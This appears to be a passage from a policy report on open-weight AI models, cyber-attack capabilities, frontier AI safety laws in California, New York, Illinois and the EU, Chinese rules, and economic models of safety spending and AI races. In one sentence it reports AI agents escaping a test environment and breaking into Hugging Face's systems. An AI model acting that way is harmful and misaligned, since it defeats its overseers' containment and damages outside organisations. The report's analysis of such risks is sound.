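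Weak refusals in Chinese models probably reflect priorities more than a lack of skill. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, in November 2025, the model's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English. Some of that difference may come from its Chinese training data. But Stanford's Graham Webster, cited by The Next Web, says China's AI rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. A developer that can train a model to avoid politically sensitive answers can presumably also train it to refuse dangerous requests, although those refusals may not survive changes to the weights.

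### The argument over open weights

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". His main argument is that a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, but a hospital can't replace its systems that fast. Epoch's Firefox experiment supports this argument, since the attacks exploited the delay between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' computers.

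Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, argues that a defence developed against one attack can stop millions of others. In the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI, a closed lab, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help defend itself. But Hugging Face employs many AI engineers, and Papadatos worries about organisations that don't.

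Security companies have also found open models useful. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Graphistry and Semgrep both found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading American models at investigating attacks or finding flaws. Defenders can run such a model on private machines without sending details of their weaknesses to another company, and no supplier can cut off their access during an attack.

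Open weights also permit outside scrutiny that closed models don't. METR can examine Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal systems only while those companies allow it, whereas anyone with enough hardware can study K3 without asking Moonshot. UK AISI says that some safety research, including work by its own staff, requires access to a model's weights. Access to the weights doesn't include the training data or the results of Moonshot's own tests, so it can supplement company disclosure but not replace it.

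Open models also reduce dependence on the few firms at the top of the market. Chinese developers have a commercial reason to encourage this. American export controls limit their supply of chips, and Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that releasing the weights lets other companies' data centres serve the users the developers can't.

Anthropic used to object to open models mainly because of intellectual property theft but now emphasises safety. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, though they accept that defenders also benefit. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warning in August that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Both companies compete with cheap open models and would gain from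 restrictions on them, but their claims about capability are close to what the two government institutes found.

It is less clear whether these capabilities have caused much harm. Early in October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had become an open model in April. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, with little sign of disaster. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people named "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his argument but is nervous about it, and concedes that "fine" may undersell an expensive and turbulent period. He also notes that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. In the Firefox case, the attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

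The disclosures can't settle the matter. Defenders find and report flaws too, so a rise in disclosures may mean software is getting safer. Closed models also contribute to the rise. A better test would compare losses before and after each major open release, but victims often take months to notice a break-in or don't report it.

Another objection is that restrictions on closed models achieve little if open ones soon catch up. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that because of advances in open models, the debate about who should have access to Mythos no longer mattered. But the 10,000 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's partners found suggest that even a few months' delay has some value if defenders use the time.

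### What can still reach open-weight models

The best opportunity for control is before release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first. This was a smaller version of what Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview, and it suggests that frontier labs' practices can spread to open-weight developers without a law. But two weeks gives companies very little time to repair their software, and Anthropic's tests suggest that the strengthened safeguards were still weak. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks covers certain closed frontier models and reportedly doesn't yet cover open ones.

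Hosting companies offer a second opportunity to limit misuse, especially of the largest models. K3's weights fill 1.56 terabytes, so it takes twenty H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold them. Few people own that much hardware, so most will use K3 through a company that does. A host can screen requests, keep records and ban users, much as a closed developer can. But each host sets its own rules, and a user banned by one can move to another. A criminal group with enough money can also rent the chips and run the model itself, and smaller models need far less equipment.

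A developer can influence hosts through its licence. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 only required very large commercial users to display the model's name. The K3 licence restricts commercial hosting by companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue. This restriction seems intended to earn money from large hosts, but Moonshot could also require filters or record-keeping when it negotiates with them. Companies that care about being sued would follow such terms, but the terms would not stop a criminal who has a copy of the weights.

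Add-on filters can give a host or a business some of the protection that a closed service includes. Mistral's Shieldstral is a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language, and Mistral says it performs as well as models seven times its size. Schools or banks could run Shieldstral alongside K3 and block whatever they chose. Because Shieldstral is separate from K3, whoever runs K3 can also leave the filter out.

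## Which developers the safety laws cover

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on the safety of general-purpose AI models, and each law applies only above certain size thresholds. The three state laws impose their main duties only on companies that have trained a very large model and earn more than $500 million a year, which in practice means the frontier labs and a few other very large companies. The EU's thresholds are much lower and don't depend on revenue, so its rules also cover mid-tier and open-weight developers. The four laws normally don't cover small firms that adapt downloaded weights.

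### The same thresholds in three states

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning after the main run. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts toward that figure, so a large company can't avoid the threshold by putting its AI lab in a small subsidiary.

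All frontier developers have light duties. With each new frontier model, they must publish basic facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff for reporting it. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days. The definition is narrow. For instance, theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury.

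Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and every three months they must send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. These quarterly summaries give officials some information about models that the public can't use, but they are confidential.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in under seven minutes at its October pace. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces no fine under it.

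New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that it combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a $100 million threshold for training costs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

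The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still goes further than California's law in some respects. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the office's costs, and the office can write further rules. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's universities.

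Illinois added an audit requirement with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and requires the developer to publish the audit report with redactions. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including by following its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

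All three states list topics that a framework must address but leave the thresholds and safeguards to the developer. A developer can also loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, and the law did not require it to keep its old promise to pause. The largest labs still set the norm, but the states can now fine them for violating their own frameworks.

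### The EU's lower thresholds

The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duties for developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission enforces these rules, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it intends to apply them. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the Act.

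The lower level normally covers models that can generate language, images or video and were trained with at least 10²³ operations. That is roughly enough to train a model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The developer must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

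The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed that threshold, which may be before training starts. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Commission counts a serious security breach as an incident even if nobody is hurt, so more events qualify than under the state laws.

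The 10²⁵ threshold is only a presumption. The underlying test is whether a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, so a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is less capable. It can't rebut the presumption by citing its safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission has wide discretion over which models count as the most advanced.

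These duties began on 2 August 2025, although models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At October's revenue rate, 3% of Anthropic's annual turnover would be about $2.4 billion. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market.

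The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but didn't suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Most of the changes were in other areas. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists delays to the rules for high-risk uses and a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also extends some relief for small businesses to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business category.

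| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation (operations) | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²³ for basic duties, 10²⁵ for systemic risk |
| Revenue for full duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No test |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
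| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### Exemptions for open-source models

The EU exempts some open-source developers from three of the basic duties: preparing technical documentation, giving information to companies that build on the model, and appointing an EU representative. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data, because publishing weights reveals little about either. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

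Many open-weight models don't qualify for the EU's open-source exemption, because the licence must let anyone use, modify and share the model for free. The European Commission rules out licences that allow only non-commercial use, as Cohere's does for Command A, and licences that require large users to pay or seek permission. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 would probably fail because it limits large commercial hosts. A developer can ban dangerous uses and keep the exemption, as long as the ban is proportionate and doesn't single out particular users.

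The state laws do not exempt open-weight models. They count releasing weights as deploying a model, so an American lab that released the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have the same duties as if it sold access to the model.

### Firms that modify someone else's model

Under the EU guidelines, a firm that modifies a model becomes responsible for the result if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Its duties then cover only the modification, unless the original posed systemic risk and the new model is therefore presumed to pose it too. A firm that can't find out or estimate the original figure instead uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original posed systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it didn't.

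The Commission acknowledges that few modifications come close to those figures. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that many European businesses only modify existing models, and that those making small changes "should not be unduly burdened".

However, the amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its safety changes. UK AISI found that users with a model's weights can often remove its refusals easily, which takes far less computation than a third of the original training. The guidelines treat the one-third rule as an indication rather than a fixed limit, so the Commission could still argue that a modification that used little computation had changed the risk significantly.

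A European firm can also become responsible for a model without modifying it. If a foreign developer clearly forbids the use of its model in the EU and a firm builds it into a product there anyway, the European Commission treats that firm as the model's provider.

### How to estimate training computation

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. The total is therefore roughly

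C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. For a mixture of experts such as K3, N should be the number of active parameters.

A model with 50 billion active parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would take

6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

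That is just under the EU's systemic-risk threshold and only 9% of the American one. The Commission allows estimates to be off by 30%, so the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10²⁵, above the EU threshold.

A developer can also estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second, and the Commission's example assumes half that speed in practice. At that rate, the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes about 56 million chip-hours to reach. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the computing costs about $112 million for the American threshold, about $11 million for the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about $112,000 for the EU's basic threshold.

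These thresholds can separate models of similar ability. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 falls below the EU's systemic-risk threshold and GPT-5 is at more than six times the threshold, though the two scored almost the same on Epoch's index. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but if it is right, GPT-5 was below the American threshold. In that case, the states' disclosure duties for new releases would not have applied to GPT-5, though OpenAI would still be a frontier developer if it had ever trained a model above that threshold.

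The EU's method of counting computation also favours followers. A developer that distils a stronger model must count the computation used to generate private training data, but not the computation used to train the stronger model. It can also leave out failed experiments and exploratory research. Followers save money mainly by not having to do this uncounted work, so they can approach the frontier while staying under the threshold meant to identify frontier models.

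### Five developers under the four laws

Every duty in all four laws almost certainly applies to Anthropic. It had the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025, and 100,000 of them could perform 10²⁶ operations in just over three weeks. Its revenue is far above $500 million.

Cohere's recurring revenue was $240 million at the end of 2025, so it doesn't count as a large developer in any of the three states. It is probably below their computation threshold too. Command A has 111 billion parameters, all of them active, and would reach 10²⁵ operations after 15 trillion training tokens and 10²⁶ after 150 trillion. The largest training set in the Commission's examples has 36 trillion tokens. Cohere has the EU's basic duties and may have the systemic-risk ones. If it spends the money it is now raising on a much larger model, it could become a frontier developer in the United States,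 with light duties until its revenue is high enough to count as large.

Mistral says it trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so running at half that speed, the chips would take 78 days to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold and more than two years to reach the threshold in the American state laws. Mistral is therefore probably outside the state laws for now. However, it plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year, and with six times as many chips it could reach the state threshold in about 130 days.

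Moonshot's K3 could easily be above the EU's systemic-risk threshold but is very unlikely to be above the American one. It activates 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so if all its 2.8 trillion parameters belonged to experts, 50 billion would be active. The real number must be higher, because such a model uses some of its parameters for every token. With 50 billion active parameters, K3 would cross the EU threshold at 33 trillion training tokens and the American one at 333 trillion.

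The last example is a start-up that sells an assistant for tax lawyers. If it further trains an existing model with 50 billion active parameters on 100 million tokens of tax documents, it uses 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. If the original model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the threshold for making the start-up responsible under the one-third rule is 3 × 10²⁴, or 100,000 times what it used. The start-up has no duties as a model developer under any of the four laws, though other parts of the AI Act may apply to its product.

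| Developer | California, New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| Cohere | Probably none | Basic duties, perhaps systemic-risk duties |
| Mistral | Probably none | Basic duties, perhaps systemic-risk duties |
| Moonshot | Probably none | Basic duties, perhaps systemic-risk duties |
| Tax start-up | None | None as a model developer |

### Why developers fall outside

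Developers most often fall outside the safety laws because they train their models with too little computation. This excludes the tax start-up and, in the United States, probably Cohere, Mistral and Moonshot. A computation threshold makes sense as long as dangerous abilities first appear in the largest training runs, but less so once efficient design and distillation let a smaller run reach the same level a few months later.

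The revenue test matters only for developers that have passed the computation threshold. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion before it had a product, enough to pay for a 10²⁶-operation training run many times over. If a company like that had done such a run, it would have had only the light duties and faced no fines for breaking them. The revenue test also particularly favors open-weight developers, because a company that gives its model away can have millions of users and modest sales.

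The safety laws may cover some foreign developers but be hard to enforce against them. The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms for the amended text. New York's law likewise depends on where a model is developed or used, but the state would have difficulty collecting a fine from a company with no staff or assets there. The state laws impose duties on developers rather than hosts, so an American cloud company can offer K3 even if nobody has published a safety framework for it. The EU has more leverage because it can order a model off its market and many developers want European customers, but it loses that leverage once people have downloaded the weights.

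### What Chinese rules require

Chinese developers face regulation at home that has no revenue or computation threshold. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

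A 2024 technical standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination and breaches of privacy. Developers must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It may refuse at most 5% of a second set of questions that it should answer.

China's rules therefore cover a small chatbot company that none of the four Western laws would cover. But the required tests concentrate on what a model says to Chinese users, and do much less to measure whether it could help someone attack a network or make a weapon. A government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework discusses weapons and loss of human control, but it is voluntary. The rules for public services also do little to regulate model weights that people download and run abroad.

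### Federal testing and the Hassabis proposal

The US federal government relies on voluntary testing, and the White House's framework for cyber risks reportedly still leaves out open-weight models. Clark describes a broader process in which government and industry worked out how to assess models for national security risks, after an executive order on AI and a dispute over export controls on Anthropic. CAISI can test open models outside the White House framework, as it did with K3 and GLM-5.2, but it can't make a Chinese developer wait for the results.

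Clark reported in July that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a more permanent arrangement, with a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under federal oversight. The new body would develop tests with federal agencies and the national laboratories, and the tests would help define which models count as frontier models. Labs would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the tests worked well, submission could soon become a legal requirement.

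A definition based on test results could cover an efficient model that falls below a computation threshold. It would also avoid the odd result that GPT-5 might not have counted as a frontier model in California. However, a model has to be tested before anyone knows whether it qualifies, whereas a developer can estimate computation before training starts.

A thirty-day wait for review is a quarter of the four-month lead that closed models have over open ones. If the rule applied only to American labs, some would object that it helped their competitors. But labs already hold finished models for months and could use part of that time for the review, which weakens that objection.

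Under the proposal, frontier labs would probably keep much of their influence over safety norms. They know the most about testing these models, and a body modeled on FINRA would draw on industry expertise and perhaps industry money. Federal oversight could limit that influence, but smaller developers would still have good reason to ask for seats on the body before its tests became law.

### Should small developers be exempt?

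Much of the cost of complying with these laws is fixed. Writing a framework, hiring an auditor and preparing reports cost a company with $100 million in revenue nearly as much as one with $50 billion. Heavy duties could therefore make mid-tier developers disappear faster and leave the market to the companies that can best afford to comply. California's legislature expressed a similar concern in SB 53, which aims to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

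According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, SB 53's sponsors responded to opposition by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits. Under the $100 million threshold, Cohere would have counted as a large developer if it had trained a big enough model.

The case against exempting smaller developers is that neither revenue nor computation measures danger directly. By October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks, though the company's last known annual revenue was below $1 billion. A law with a revenue threshold may not cover a developer until after its model's weights are public, when the law can do little about them. SB 53 itself states that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed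 at that time".

Exempting the tax start-up is much easier to defend than exempting a developer whose model is a few months behind the frontier. Requiring safety frameworks from thousands of small developers that adapt existing models would create a lot of paperwork and catch few dangerous models, and criminals who strip out a model's refusals wouldn't comply. Few enough companies can train a near-frontier model that governments could test each one's models before release, regardless of the company's revenue.

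By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, which is difficult when developers keep their training computation secret. The department can only recommend changes, so any new threshold would need another vote in the legislature.

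## What economic models predict about safety spending

A safety programme costing $20 million a year would take 8.3% of revenue at a firm earning $240 million, Cohere's recurring revenue at the end of 2025. At a firm earning $50 billion, about OpenAI's current rate, it would take 0.04%. If the larger firm spent the same share as the smaller one, its programme would cost almost $4.2 billion.

This example treats the whole cost as fixed, and many safety costs are. However many customers it has, a developer writes one framework, tests each model for dangerous abilities before release, trains it to refuse harmful requests, and protects one set of weights. Like the main training run, these are sunk costs in Sutton's sense. Other costs grow with use, because filters run on every request, staff review flagged conversations, and accidents become more frequent. A filter that adds 2% to the cost of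 answering a request does so for both firms. A developer that only releases weights avoids most of these running costs, because whoever runs the model decides whether to pay for a filter.

Fixed costs explain which firms can afford safety work, but a rich firm may still choose not to pay for it. Economists have built several models of that choice. The models reach different conclusions about whether competition helps safety, mostly because they make different assumptions about who is harmed when something goes wrong.

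### When buyers pay for accidents

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that buy access to it. The buyers might be travel agencies that use the model to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses money or reputation, and the provider doesn't. The game has four steps:

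1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each buyer negotiates an access fee with the provider.
3. Each buyer decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The buyers compete by choosing how much to produce.

Safety training is a one-off expense, while accident costs rise with the amount of text the model processes. If K is the effective amount of safety training behind a product, accidents cost b/K^β for each unit sold. When β is 1, doubling the training halves that cost. A buyer keeps adding training until another example would cost more than it saves, which gives a target of

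K = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Here λ is the cost of one training example, and A measures how much profit the buyer loses when its unit costs rise. If the provider has already reached the target, the buyer adds nothing. Because A is proportional to the size of the market, when β is 1, buyers do ten times as much safety training in a market 100 times as large. Spending therefore grows with the market but falls as a share of revenue.

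Competition affects safety training through A. A buyer with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. The buyer profits from this, but the industry gains nothing when customers move from one firm to another. Buyers therefore tend to do more safety training than would maximize the industry's total profit. With five buyers whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), A is 2.33 times the value that would maximize industry profit. If β is 1, they do √2.33, or about 1.5, times as much training as would maximize that profit.

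This extra spending isn't necessarily wasteful. If we also count what customers gain from lower prices, the best level of spending in the same example is about 1.6 times the profit-maximizing level, slightly more than the buyers choose. Even that figure leaves out the direct harm accidents do to customers.

The provider has a weaker incentive because it gains from a safer model only through higher fees, and bargaining gives it only part of each buyer's gain. Suppose it charges a flat fee and captures half of that gain, and that n of its training examples are worth only √n to a buyer because they are less relevant to the buyer's task. It then does a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. As long as buyers still add their own training, they make up the difference, and the final products are just as safe. But five buyers each pay for work the provider could have done once.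 Final products are less safe only when the provider should have trained the model past the buyers' own safety target.

Tsoy also finds that when buyers can use an open-weight model instead, they can bargain harder and fees fall, but the provider does as much safety training as before. The provider's investment depends on how much one more training example adds to the value of the deal, and the open-weight alternative changes only what a buyer would have without a deal.

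That result has two limits. The provider still has to cover its costs, so it would leave the market if fees fell far enough, and a mid-tier developer would presumably reach that point before a frontier lab. A buyer that actually switches to the open-weight model loses the benefit of the provider's safety training, so its product may be less safe.

Making the provider liable for accidents does not always increase safety spending. If a regulator moves part of the buyers' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees and nothing else changes. New liability increases safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it mainly makes the product less profitable.

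Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk, which matters a great deal here. A travel agency will pay for a model that gives fewer wrong answers about refunds, but it has little reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help a stranger attack a hospital's network, because the agency wouldn't suffer the harm.

### When the public watches the largest firm

*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) analyzes how much data a new company needs to compete with an established one. Each company has a stock of training examples and chooses what share to label with the most useful answer and what share with the safest. It tries to make its model as useful as possible while keeping safety violations below a limit. The established company has the stricter limit, because regulators and the public watch it more closely. Both companies choose once, without reacting to each other, and customers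 then pick the more useful model.

The established company can't escape the cost of its safety limit by collecting more data. If it has unlimited data and labels a share α of it for usefulness, its performance error is

(1 − α)² × L,

where L measures how far usefulness and safety conflict. With 20% of examples labelled for safety, the error never falls below 0.04L. A new company with no safety limit can label everything for usefulness, and its error falls towards zero as its dataset grows. It can therefore catch up with a finite amount of data.

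Tighter scrutiny of the established company makes it much easier for a new company to compete. If the established company has to raise its safety share from 20% to 30%, its minimum error rises by a factor of 2.25, to 0.09L. The new company's error falls in proportion to N^(−0.34), where N is the number of its examples and the exponent comes from earlier measurements of language models. It can therefore compete with about one-eleventh as much data as before, since 2.25^(1/0.34) is about 11. This figure is rough because the theorem leaves out constants.

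When the established company has limited data, the new company's advantage depends on how much data the established company has. If that amount is small, the new company needs about as much. In a middle range, a sixteenfold increase in the established company's data raises the amount the new company needs eightfold. Beyond that range, the amount the new company needs stops growing.

The new company can also compete under a looser safety limit of its own, but its advantage shrinks quickly as the two limits get closer. Halving the difference between the performance each limit allows multiplies the data the new company needs by about eight, or by fifteen or more if the difference is already small.

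This result gives mid-sized firms a possible way into a market whose fixed costs would otherwise keep them out. But Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that the new company succeeds by being less safe, which they call "a race to the bottom for safety".

The conclusion depends on safety making an AI model less useful. A company that tests network security might well choose a model that refuses fewer requests than Anthropic's Opus 4.7, but a bank that wants accurate advice may find a safer model more useful. The economic model also assumes that all customers want the same thing, and it doesn't examine whether the new company survives after entering the market.

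The American state laws match the assumption of unequal scrutiny. But because they let developers choose their own safeguards, they may not force a large lab to give up enough performance for smaller rivals to benefit.

### When the first to finish wins everything

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ, set by chance. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

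A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when

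s = μ/(e × n),

up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose complete safety. Five teams choose s = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

The formulas for the other cases give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
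| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and greater enmity both make a disaster more likely. Better information also raises the risk, which is less intuitive. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, as does a leader that sees a strong rival close behind. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, e. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.25 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.25 and runs a 75% risk of disaster.

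More competitors can occasionally reduce the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, mainly the weak teams cut corners on safety, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. This effect matters when capability counts for much more than cutting corners. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

AI developers are probably closest to the last column of the table, since public benchmarks show roughly where everyone stands. If open-weight developers follow four months behind, Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that they make the leaders less careful. But it assumes that the first AI determines the whole outcome and that only the winner's precautions matter. Neither assumption fits the current market well, because several companies can profit at once and a follower's model, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3, can do harm even if it isn't first.

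### More recent models of the race

A working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn looks at how firms divide their resources between speed and safety. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the paper also finds that additional firms make the race riskier, because each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Firms may even keep racing when they expect the race to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hurt them even if they stayed out, and taking part gives them a chance to win.

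The paper also finds that when there are only a few firms, giving them more resources can improve safety, because they can then pursue both speed and precautions. Limits on computing power could reduce safety. On this account, a market with a few rich labs may be safer than one with many mid-sized competitors, provided the small firms aren't in the race.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can make firms release AI products too late as well as too early. In its model, two firms each choose to release a product immediately or to test it first and possibly release it later. The first to release gains a larger share of the market, which can push both to release too early. This is more likely when their technologies are similar, because a firm whose own product is safe then expects its rival's to be safe too, and has more to gain from getting ahead.

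But when the two firms' products are similar, one firm's release also reveals whether the other's product is safe. If testing isn't very informative, each firm may wait for the other to take the risk. This can lead to fewer early releases than would be best for the two firms together.

Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw a product that turns out to be unsafe. An open-weight developer can't withdraw released weights. Its rivals can still learn from the release, but the harm may continue after they have.

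### Why a developer gives its model away

These models take a developer's openness as given or leave it out. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a business decision. A developer sets a fee and decides how open to make its model, for example whether to release weights, tools and documentation. A customer then adapts the model for an application and learns to use it well. In the second period, a rival arrives with a cheap model, and the customer decides whether to switch.

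Openness has opposite effects on the developer's business. It makes the model cheaper to adapt, so the customer uses it more. But some of the published tools and methods also make it easier to adopt the rival's model. The customer stays if

k × first-period use ≥ openness,

where k measures how much its experience with this particular model reduces later costs. With the values Xu and colleagues use in one illustration, the developer's most profitable choices are:

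| Value of k | Fee | Openness (maximum 1.5) | Customer's later choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | High (2.5) | 1.5 | Switches to the rival |
| 0.20 | High (2.5) | 0.33 | Stays |
| 0.25 | Low (0.5) | 1.29 | Stays |

When experience matters little, the developer expects to lose the customer, so it opens the model fully and earns what it can now. When experience matters more, the developer restricts openness to keep the customer. When experience matters a great deal, the developer can open the model again, because a low fee encourages heavy use and the customer becomes reluctant to leave.

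A rule that forces full openness can backfire in the last case. The developer can no longer keep the customer, so it stops charging a low fee to win future business. The higher fee may reduce use by more than the extra openness increases it. Information that goes only to a regulator doesn't necessarily help rivals in the same way, but Xu and colleagues don't show that confidential disclosure would avoid the problem.

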